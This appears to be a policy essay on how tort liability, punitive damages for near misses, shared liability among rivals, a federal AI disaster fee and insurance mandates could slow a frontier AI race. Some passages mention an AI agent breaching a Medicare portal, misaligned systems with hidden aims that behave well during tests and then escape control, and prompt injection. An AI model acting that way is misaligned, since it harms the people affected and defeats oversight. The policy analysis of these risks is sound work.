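If the jury settled on a 1-in-10-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster and a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the award would be $10 million. But reasonable experts could easily differ by a factor of ten in either direction on each probability, so the award could range from $100,000 to $1 billion.

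The breach also shows how a near miss can stay hidden. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal only after OpenAI's email, and OpenAI found the breach only by searching its own records. If half of all near misses never come to light, q is half as large and the award should double. Polinsky and Shavell have long argued that punitive damages should make up for injurers who are never sued. But a larger award gives a company more reason not to search its records or send such an email, so Weil's rule would probably need a legal duty to report incidents, with heavy penalties for concealment.

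### Constitutional limits

American courts would probably reject most of these awards today, because malice or recklessness would be hard to prove in most AI cases and the awards would exceed the Supreme Court's limits under the Due Process Clause.

The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). A car insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The Utah courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Utah's highest court had defended the amount partly because the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, which is close to the reason for dividing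 by q. The justices replied that this argument had little to do with the actual harm. In Weil's clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Limiting them to nine times the compensation would cut them from $2 billion to $90 million.

An earlier case is more helpful to Weil. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), an oil company had used a worthless deed to try to reduce the royalties it owed. The justices upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, because the scheme could have cost its victims millions if it had succeeded. The lead opinion quotes an example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could still award thousands of dollars in punitive damages against him.

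The gunman's shot is a near miss in Weil's sense, but the precedent has limits. The oil company acted fraudulently, whereas an AI developer that ran the customary tests did not. Also, most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm are not plaintiffs in the case. Stier explains in *Judicial Review of Individual Punitive Damages Awards* that the Supreme Court has increasingly treated punitive damages as personal to each plaintiff. A jury may consider harm to others when judging how badly the defendant behaved, but it may not award one plaintiff the share that belongs to someone else.

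Weil accepts that judges are unlikely to make these changes. He told AXRP that state legislatures could remove the malice requirement, and that a statute would give companies advance warning, which might resolve much of the constitutional concern about fair notice. His point about notice is plausible, but a statute cannot override a constitutional limit on the ratio. Legislatures also rarely make it easier to sue. Weil hopes that if politicians ever seriously consider banning or pausing frontier AI, making companies pay for the risk will look moderate by comparison.

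### Can juries price a disaster that didn't happen?

Weil argues that juries don't need to be accurate in each case. A developer choosing a release date responds to the average award it expects, so errors cancel out if juries are as likely to guess too high as too low. Each side would bring experts, as in other technical cases.

Jury errors stop cancelling out once some awards exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose the correct award is $150 billion and juries are equally likely to award $50 billion or $250 billion. A developer with $200 billion would pay $125 billion on average. A fixed formula would make awards vary less. The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed one that increases damages with the number of warning signs from a checklist that are present in an accident. Weil considers that formula arbitrary and thinks many of the checklist items would still require judgment.

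An essay in Lawfare by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that regulation should take priority over tort law for frontier AI. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the danger, and must do so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is a fair point about information, but a regulator can revise a bad rule before anyone relies on it for long, while a jury's estimate becomes known only years after the release. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suspects that developers would find it easier to reduce such a distant and noisy penalty by hiring better lawyers than by doing safety research.

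### Suppressed warnings and missing ones

A developer could also try to prevent near misses without making disasters any less likely. The formula partly guards against this by raising the award as near misses become less likely. Suppose the expected harm from disasters is $100 million and a developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The award doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $100 million. But a developer with $200 billion can't pay the full award once the chance falls below 0.05 per cent. Any further cut lowers its expected payment, which reaches zero if it eliminates near misses altogether.

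Weil acknowledged this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes giving heavy weight to how closely each injury is linked to the larger danger. If a narrow filter could prevent an injury without reducing the risk of catastrophe, that injury would carry a small award, and the developer would gain little by filtering it out. This works only if the court can tell whether a fix also reduces the risk of catastrophe, which AI researchers often can't. An economic model by Chen is consistent with the concern. In the model, raising liability for ordinary AI accidents above the actual harm can make society better off, but when companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability alone can't produce the best outcome and regulation may do better.

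Some disasters might come without warning, because a capable model with hidden aims could behave well until it could do enormous damage. Weil thinks near misses would still be fairly likely, because some misaligned systems will have narrow or short-term goals, like the one in the clinical trial, and others will try something ambitious and fail. He also points out that the prospect of damages can deter developers even if no near miss ever happens, as long as they think one is likely enough to be worth avoiding. But he concedes that if developers can be confident there will be no near misses, they will take too much risk and other policies will be needed. If the chance of a near miss were one in a million, even the $100 million risk would require an award of $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

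Weil also points out that a developer can speed up the race without being liable for the harm that results. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. OpenAI might be liable, but no court would hold Meta responsible.

### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Under Friedman's proposal, when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damages, all the other frontier developers would pay the rest. Meta, for example, might have to pay for a catastrophe that another developer caused. American insurers already have a similar arrangement. When an insurer fails, state guaranty associations collect money from the surviving companies to pay its customers.

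Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses financial measures to set what banks pay. Suppose a catastrophe costs $500 billion and the responsible developer pays all it has, $100 billion. If three rivals have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the remaining risk, they pay $200 billion, $120 billion and $80 billion. The victims recover everything if the rivals have the money, which they would not after a disaster on the scale of Covid.

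The simplest trigger is the insolvency of the responsible company. This limits moral hazard, since a developer can't pass any of the cost to its rivals until it has lost everything. But Friedman worries that a company might fail just as it was about to make a safety breakthrough, or that a less scrupulous owner might buy its models. He considers other triggers, including a fixed sum, a percentage of what the company can pay, and a decision by a public authority. Each would let the company survive and so weaken its incentive to be careful. To compensate, he would treat the rivals' payments as loans that the company must repay, or cut off its access to government grants.

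Because the proposal takes effect only when a developer is insolvent, it does not increase what that developer loses from its own accident. Any extra care has to come from pressure by its rivals. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) argues that rivals would have good reason to apply this pressure, because each would have a financial stake in the others' safety. They might share safety tools, agree to outside audits, or form an insurance company together, as many large American law firms have done, and charge careless members more. Friedman thinks even moral hazard could help, since a company that suspects its rivals of relying on its money will watch them more closely.

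The formula for dividing the bill gives developers less reason to be careful. A developer that tests a model for three months uses about as much computing power as one that tests for three days, and may earn as much revenue, so it would owe about the same share. It could reduce its share by building smaller models, but not by testing them for longer before release.

Shared liability could make a race worse. Suppose two companies have $100 billion each and either could cause a $200 billion disaster. Under ordinary strict liability, the one that causes it loses $100 billion and the other loses nothing, so each has some reason to let the other take the risk of going first. Under Friedman's rule, both lose $100 billion, whichever causes the disaster. In Tan's model, a loss that a company suffers whether it leads or follows does not discourage it from going first. If releasing first would stop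 a rival from releasing at all, a company that believes its model is safer would have an extra reason to hurry. This effect would be weaker with more companies, because each would pay a smaller part of a rival's shortfall.

On the other hand, shared liability makes a company bear some of the cost of provoking its rivals. If Meta's actions cause OpenAI to cut its testing, Meta can expect to pay more. Neither ordinary liability nor Weil's punitive damages would have this effect. Which effect is stronger depends on whether companies think they can influence each other's pace or expect their rivals to release as fast as possible regardless.

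The companies would probably have to make agreements with each other to slow the race reliably, which brings back the antitrust problem that separate charges were meant to avoid. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine cooperation on safety, but he would put an explicit exemption in the statute to remove doubt. The scope of that exemption would matter a great deal, because shared tools and audits are fairly easy to defend, while an agreement on release dates looks like an agreement to limit output.

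If Congress passed an exemption broad enough to cover release dates, the companies could agree to slow down without Friedman's rule. His rule would add a financial reason to reach and enforce an agreement. The rule might also give large developers an excuse to impose standards that newcomers can't meet, so an exemption would need some public supervision. Like Weil's proposal, it depends on the underlying liability law, because rivals have no shortfall to cover if victims can't win their case against the developer.

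### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would avoid both the wait for a near miss and the need for cooperation. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power, and the government would cover the uninsurable harm. The fee would equal the expected cost of that harm, so a developer would pay $10 billion for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Weil's rule charges the same amount on average, but as a 1 per cent chance of owing $1 trillion. A $10 billion fee is high but payable, since it is less than Anthropic's revenue for a single quarter.

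The fee works as a tax on risk, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. It would apply even if a disaster came without warning, and it could cover human extinction, although the government couldn't compensate anyone for that. The amount would depend on the monetary value officials assigned to each kind of disaster.

To estimate the probabilities, the government would survey experts each year, including the developers. Trout proposes paying them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn money if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 per cent of the experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000 but the group expected only 15 per cent to say so, those who gave that answer receive a reward. The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of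 what others think. Someone with an unusual view will usually expect it to be more common than the group predicts, so stating it gives them the best chance of a reward, provided most of the others are honest too.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, so that they affect only what its rivals pay. All the developers would save money if they agreed to lie, but each would gain by telling the truth and raising its competitors' costs. Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and make sure that most of the experts were independent.

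Even honest experts may be wrong, and they disagree widely about AI. In the 2023 survey that Friedman cites, a tenth of the respondents put the chance of an extinction-level event at 25 per cent or more, at least five times the median answer. A fee based on their estimates would be at least five times as high as one based on the median. Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing.

The fee also comes at the wrong time to discourage a hurried release. Trout criticises the US government's fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. His own fee has a similar weakness if it depends mainly on computing power. It would discourage developers from training very large models, but a developer that has already paid saves nothing by testing for longer and may even want to release sooner to recover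 the money.

This could change if the government charged the fee at release and reduced it for better testing. In the $10 billion example, a first month of testing that removed 39 per cent of the risk would save the developer $3.9 billion, far more than the $200 million cost of waiting. But the government would have to judge how safe each model was, and Weil told AXRP that nobody can yet do this reliably. He favours a tax on carbon because every ton does the same damage, but two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks.

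Trout would spend the revenue on safety research, which companies tend to underfund. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. Under the standard formula, called quadratic funding, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one company gives a project $100 million, the government adds nothing. If four companies give $25 million each, the government adds $300 million, for a total of $400 million. Companies could exploit this by secretly funding one another's projects, so it would also need protection against collusion.

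A more basic objection is that the public would be insuring private companies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits, and could encourage countries to compete by weakening their AI rules. Trout answers that governments already bear this risk, because they can't credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. A fee at least makes developers pay for the risk, but only if it covers the full expected harm, and the politically influential AI industry would press to keep it low.

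The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators and their insurers pay for an accident up to a limit and the government deals with the excess. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI, and notes that the government could demand security measures and transparency in return. Weil objects that capping liability makes sense for compensating victims but removes the developer's reason to prevent the worst accidents. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit so far, but any insurer of rare disasters can expect a profit until a disaster happens.

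## Insurance mandates and the record of compulsory cover

An insurance mandate leaves insurers to judge how dangerous each model is, and they lose money if they are wrong, whereas a government that charges a fee for each model has to make that judgment itself. American law already requires insurance or an equivalent guarantee from nuclear plants, airlines, space launch companies, oil producers and gas stations.

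### From a distant loss to a premium

A developer without insurance risks a loss that may never come and cannot exceed the value of the company. An insurance mandate requires the developer to pay a premium before it releases anything.

A developer with $20 billion in assets that faces a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion accident can pay for only a fifth of the harm, and if its rival releases at once, it doesn't wait. Suppose the law requires it to carry another $20 billion of cover, which pays out once its own assets are gone. If the premium equals the insurer's expected claims and falls as testing reduces the risk, the developer bears the expected cost of $40 billion of harm. Its collectable share, s, rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the point at which delay begins. A $2 billion policy would raise the share only to 0.22.

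| Cover above $20 billion of assets | Collectable share (s) | Delay if the rival releases at once | Delay if the rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | none | 0.4 months |
| $2 billion | 0.22 | none | 0.6 months |
| $20 billion | 0.4 | none, but any more cover would cause one | 1.8 months |
| $80 billion | 1 | 1.8 months | 3.7 months |

With slightly more than $20 billion of cover, two such developers would no longer both release immediately, because each would do better to wait, whatever the other did. But Trout expects commercial insurers to offer far less than that for catastrophic AI risks.

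A premium also reduces the effect of a developer's overconfidence. Trout argued in 2024 that insurance turns a very uncertain future cost into a certain present one. Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance of an accident at 0.3 per cent, while the insurer correctly puts it at 1 per cent. If its rival waits, the developer still releases immediately when uninsured, but waits about a month when it has $20 billion of cover, because its premium is based on the insurer's estimate.

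These gains depend on the premium falling as the developer tests more. A flat premium can even make a rich developer less careful. A company with $100 billion would normally wait 1.8 months, but only 1.4 months if a flat-premium policy covered its first $20 billion of losses.

### The insurer's veto

A developer that would lose $1 billion for every month it waits releases immediately even under full liability, so a premium will not slow it much either. But if the law makes insurance a condition of release, an insurer can hold the developer back by refusing cover, whatever the developer's reason for hurrying. The insurer gets no share of the prize for coming first, and it has to pay if the model causes an accident.

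However, an insurer would cover some releases that are bad for society, because its loss stops at the policy limit. On a $2 billion policy against the $100 billion accident, it expects to pay $20 million. It could profitably sell that policy for $50 million, even though the release creates $1 billion of expected harm. It is more likely to refuse when it thinks a claim is probable or can't judge the risk. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) accepts that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

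Nuclear power shows that a lack of cover can hold up an industry. According to Trout, American utilities largely refused to build reactors in the 1950s until they could get affordable insurance. Rispoli (2026), in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, warns that builders of new small reactors could face similar obstacles, because regulators require cover and few insurers offer it. Rispoli works for an insurance broker, which has an interest in persuading builders to contact it early. Uncertainty about liability can have the same effect. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Japanese lenders held back from an American reactor project because they had no written promise that they would not be liable for a meltdown.

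All of these delays came from scarce cover or unsettled law, which hold up careful and careless companies alike, and not from an insurer deciding that a particular reactor was unsafe. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices, "that is the system working". That is reasonable if safer rivals can buy cover for less. But if no insurer will cover any developer, the mandate becomes an unplanned ban, and Trout calls halting AI development in this way a pyrrhic victory.

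An insurance mandate that applied only at release would have missed both the Hugging Face intrusion and the Medicare breach, since OpenAI was using the models involved internally. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover everything a developer does. The insurer would reassess its coverage when the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights, or found abilities beyond those already tested. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates without separate approval.

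### Inspections and policy conditions

Insurers can require specific precautions as well as charge premiums. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with multi-factor authentication. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. To address racing, a policy could require the developer to finish agreed tests before using a model internally or selling it. Managers who wanted to shorten the tests during a "code red" would have to ask the insurer first.

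A condition in a developer's insurance policy needs a penalty for breach, but insurers usually respond to a breach by refusing the claim, which would leave victims unpaid. A mandate could instead require the insurer to pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private auditors. Weil objects that auditors who depend on developers for repeat business have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. He prefers the model of the early Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. The insurers wanted honest results because they paid when buildings burned. Weil thinks an amendment to the bill could connect its audits to compulsory insurance.

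Insurers can be lenient too. Trout expects insurers in a new, competitive market to underprice cover to win customers and collect data on losses. Underpricing eventually loses them money on claims, but if disasters are rare, an insurer could approve many hurried releases before a disaster happens.

### The nuclear mandate

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the precedent that AI insurance proposals cite most. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021) that Congress wanted to guarantee money for the victims of a nuclear accident and to encourage private companies to build reactors. Reactor owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). In return, the Act limits the total they can owe.

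The table gives the current amounts from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors.)

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective payments | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total |
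| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, or about $750 million in total |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The industry's total liability is therefore a little over $16 billion. Each site must carry the largest private policy on the market (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The policy's $500 million is a lifetime limit for the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, so claims from one accident reduce what remains for the next.

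Owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident uses up the private policy at the site. Every owner then pays an equal share of the remaining damage for each of its reactors, up to the cap. This saves owners money in ordinary years, but victims depend on the owners being able to pay later. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined this payment requirement after limited liability companies had begun to own plants.

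American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the private layer. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants and give each an engineering rating, and a poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.

A separate company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures the plants themselves. It is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and its members have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections and shares good practice. Trout describes a case in which a utility's two top executives ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took its warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, which led to the executives' dismissal.

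### Has the nuclear mandate worked?

The scheme did compensate people after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and later paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. The last litigation ended in 2003.

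The insurers also seem to have judged the danger well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once per 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. The engineering ratings broadly match the NRC's assessments of the plants, so the inspections identify weaker ones.

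It is much less clear that insurance made the plants safer. The NRC licenses and inspects every reactor, so its rules could explain most of the improvement. The financial incentive is also weak. If the owner of a single reactor caused a $16 billion accident, it would owe about $166 million in retrospective payments and surcharge, or 1 per cent of the harm. It would owe the same if another company's reactor had caused the accident. Owners have much more to lose from damage to their own plants, but that would be true without the Act.

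Adjusted for inflation, the maximum private policy is not much larger than in 1957. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that critics call the Act a subsidy because the public bears the harm above the liability limit. Trout would also cap liability for AI, but well above what a developer could pay on its own. He suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making companies more careful.

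Nuclear power is also a poor test of whether a mandate can slow a race. Congress passed the Act partly to get reactors built sooner, and utilities with local monopolies did not lose customers to whoever finished first. The scheme is good evidence that a mandate can create a competent specialist insurer, but compulsory cover for oil wells and fuel tanks provides more useful evidence that such cover reduces harm.

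### Oil wells in Texas

An oil producer is supposed to seal, or plug, a well that has stopped producing. An unplugged well can pollute groundwater. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the usual cost of plugging at $20,000 to $180,000, but a small company can avoid that cost by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well to the state.

In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to buy a bond that pays for environmental damage if the company can't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the bond's price according to the producer's finances and safety record.

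Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what happened. The rule applied to each company when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare similar companies that had to buy bonds at different times. The results include these figures from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*:

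- **Companies leaving the industry.** About 16 per cent left in the first year, instead of an expected 10 per cent. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28 per cent left. Among the largest fifth, 7 per cent did.
- **Production.** The smallest 80 per cent of producers cut their output by about 5 per cent after buying a bond. Licence renewals in the years before and after had no measurable effect.
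- **Orphan wells.** Small companies that closed had been leaving about nine orphan wells for every 100 leases they operated. The figure fell to about three.
- **Rule violations.** The rate fell by about 23 per cent.

The results for orphan wells and violations come from comparing the years before and after the law, so other changes may have contributed. But the number of orphan wells fell suddenly when the rule took effect, and large producers, which had left few such wells before, showed no clear change. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

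The Texas law mainly affected companies that had been too poor to pay for the damage they caused. A similar mandate for AI could reduce the advantage of a rival with $5 billion in assets that would otherwise release an untested model while a richer leader was still testing. With $20 billion of compulsory cover, the rival's collectable share would rise from 0.05 to 0.25. If the leader also waited, the rival would then wait nearly a month instead of releasing immediately. As in Texas, some small companies would probably close, leaving the largest with less competition.

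The law did not solve the problem permanently. Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow*. The bonds were too small, covering only a sixth of clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Companies can also sell old wells to companies with fewer assets to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American wells with low revenue often go to companies with low revenue, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a sale.

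An AI developer could likewise pass an ageing model to a thinly funded company. To prevent this, a mandate would have to require the same cover from whoever takes over the model. Lawmakers would also need to raise the required amount as models become more dangerous.

### Underground fuel tanks

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared two ways of providing compulsory cover. In 1988, the US government began requiring filling stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of cover per incident. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created public funds to provide this cover. A station paid the same to join whether it had new fibreglass tanks or old steel ones that were likely to rust.

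By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to save its fund, while Michigan closed its fund and left stations to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged less for safer tanks, so owners had a reason to replace or close the worst ones before they leaked.

Yin and colleagues followed individual sites over 14 years. After the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent in Michigan relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. This avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and, at about $125,000 per leak, saved around $400 million in clean-up costs.

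Comparisons between public and private insurance often mislead because riskier customers choose one or the other. That was unlikely here, because the subsidised fund was the better deal for every owner wherever it existed. There was also reason to expect more leaks in Michigan than in neighbouring states. National rules on rust protection were reducing leaks at the same time, but they applied in all the states. Owners might have hidden leaks from private insurers, though federal law imposed a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report one. The main weakness is that only one state made the change, so something else particular to Michigan could explain part of the fall in leaks.

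Owners in every state had to have cover, so the study is evidence for pricing by risk, not for mandates in general. The Michigan fund resembled the flat-price policy described above, which compensates victims without rewarding care. Trout expects the same weakness in the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which is funded mostly by a fixed tax per barrel. An insurer can easily check the age and material of a fuel tank but may struggle to find equally reliable signs of danger in an AI model.

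### Two designs for an AI mandate

Trout gives the most detailed comparison of AI insurance mandates. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain from a mandate, although it did not fund his research. He describes one version that he expects to fail and another that he recommends.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
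| Who needs cover | Many developers and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small everyday accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophic causes | Insurers must cover causes such as biological weapons and infrastructure failure |
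| Eligible insurers | Almost any, including captives | Highly rated insurers only, and no pure captives |

Insurers would probably be willing to sell the broad version, but it would do little to reduce racing. For the developer with $20 billion in assets, $100 million of cover raises s from 0.2 to 0.201. Insurers would probably also exclude the catastrophes that most worry supporters of a mandate, and wait for claims before studying the risk closely.

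The largest developers would avoid outside insurers by using captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. If Google paid a premium to its own captive, the money and the risk would stay inside the group, and no outsider could refuse cover. A funded captive could still help victims, because the developer could not promise the same money to its computing suppliers. US airlines already have a similar option. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* notes that they can set aside enough money to meet their minimum cover instead of buying a policy.

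Trout's preferred version would be harder to supply. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophic AI risks, for 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit a year. He expects that nobody would sell cover above about $500 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry builds shared tools for collecting data and modelling disasters.

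At a premium of 6 to 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or about a day of Anthropic's recent revenue. The developer could easily afford this, so the premium alone would not stop a release. It could still encourage testing if it fell with the risk. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover against a 1 per cent risk is also $200 million, so an expensive $2 billion policy could give a developer as much reason to test as a fairly priced policy ten times as large. But much of the high price would reflect the insurers' uncertainty, which a few more weeks of testing might not reduce.

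To make the cover available, Trout would encourage frontier developers to form a mutual. If they failed to, the government would force insurers into a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers. He prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members, could borrow their engineers, and would have a strong interest in paying for safety research that benefits them all.

A mutual of AI developers would have problems that the nuclear mutual does not. With only a few members, it would need years to build up enough money to pay a large claim. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, they would need two years to save $2 billion, even if the mutual had no other costs. Its members might also share the overconfidence that the premium is supposed to correct, though Trout's requirement for a high credit rating would make deliberate underpricing harder.

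Developers that jointly owned an insurer could also veto a competitor's release by refusing it cover, which would raise antitrust questions. Independent managers could make these decisions, and Congress could set rules on when the insurer must offer cover. A pool owned by outside insurers would largely avoid this conflict of interest, though Trout expects it to charge more and do less to prevent accidents.

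Either arrangement would probably create a monopoly. A monopoly removes the pressure to underprice and lets the insurer keep more of the benefit from safety research, since no competitor can take the customers it has made safer. But Trout warns that under negligence, a monopoly insurer could have a reason to keep industry standards low, because courts compare developers with common practice. Strict liability removes that reason, since the insurer must pay for accidents regardless of the standard.

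Trout's $2 billion minimum is the same for a modest new model and one that could help make a biological weapon. For commercial space launches, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest probable loss from each launch and sets the required cover accordingly, up to $500 million for claims by the public. Weil has proposed a similar approach for AI, in which the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous abilities. The government would have to measure those abilities, but it could let insurers set the premium.

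### A three-tier federal scheme

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes adding two layers to compulsory insurance. Frontier developers would carry private liability cover, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rarest and largest losses. To be eligible, developers would have to meet safety criteria, which the government could change as the technology developed. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes Price-Anderson as its model.

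Federal reinsurance could make insurers more willing to sell cover by capping their losses. But the industry pool may cover the wrong losses. In the nuclear scheme, owners share only the damage that exceeds a site's private policy. Stetler's pool would share smaller and more frequent losses, which a large AI developer could often pay for by itself. If a careless developer could pass these losses to its rivals, it would have less reason to test for the accidents that liability is best at preventing. Charging members based on their own claims records would help, as it did for fuel tanks in Michigan. Federal reinsurance would also weaken the incentive to be careful if its price didn't vary with risk, and the disasters it covers are too rare for claims to guide that price.

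## Whether insurers can price a frontier release

Private insurers also have almost no AI disasters to learn from, so they would have to judge a new model's risk before it caused any claims. Premiums could slow a race only if insurers charged more for a rushed release than for a careful one, and told the developer so before it chose a release date.

### What an insurer would need to see

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and $20 billion of compulsory cover, and its rival also holds back. If the premium falls in step with the remaining risk, the developer waits 1.8 months before release. If the insurer fixed the premium at the start of the year, the developer waits only about two weeks, because further testing protects only its own assets. If the insurer's measurements detect half of each fall in risk, the developer waits 1.3 months. The table lists the evidence that an insurer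 could use.

| Evidence | What the insurer could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | What harm the model can do, and how often testers get past its safeguards | Testers may miss an ability, and a model with hidden aims may behave well during tests |
| Incident history | How often the developer's earlier models caused harm or escaped control | The new model may differ, and the developer may not know about every incident |
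| Safeguards | Which requests the filters block, and whether they also cover use inside the company | A safeguard may exist on paper but work badly |
| Time spent testing | Whether managers cut short the tests they had planned | A developer could let the model sit idle and count the days |

Testing time is the easiest of these to check and the most direct sign of haste, but an insurer can infer little about risk from it without knowing what the tests found. Incident records can be badly out of date. OpenAI had documented its agent's June 2026 breach of the Australian Medicare portal by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened, so an insurer pricing a release in July might have seen a clean record.

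The insurer would also have to reprice quickly. Cyber insurers usually update their policies once a year, but a frontier developer may release several models in that time and can decide within days to shorten a test. The insurer and developer could agree on a price list in advance. For $20 billion of cover against the 1 per cent risk in the earlier examples, a fair premium is $200 million for an untested model, $121 million after a month of effective testing and $74 million after two. Managers could then see what a shortcut would cost before taking it, provided the discounts depended on test results and not just on the time elapsed.

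### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance pays for the costs of data breaches, ransomware and similar attacks. It grew after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report breaches of personal information. People sued when they learned that their data had been stolen, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which precautions worked and charge lower premiums to companies that took them, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers.

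In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers mostly failed to price cyber risk well and will probably fail with AI risk in the same way. Insurers lacked data because the law did not require companies to report most attacks other than breaches of personal information. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. AI incidents may be even harder to count. If a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim and the insurer may never learn that a model was involved.

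Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were careful. Most relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. So most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. If insurers set premiums this way for frontier developers, a developer would pay the same after two weeks of testing as after three months.

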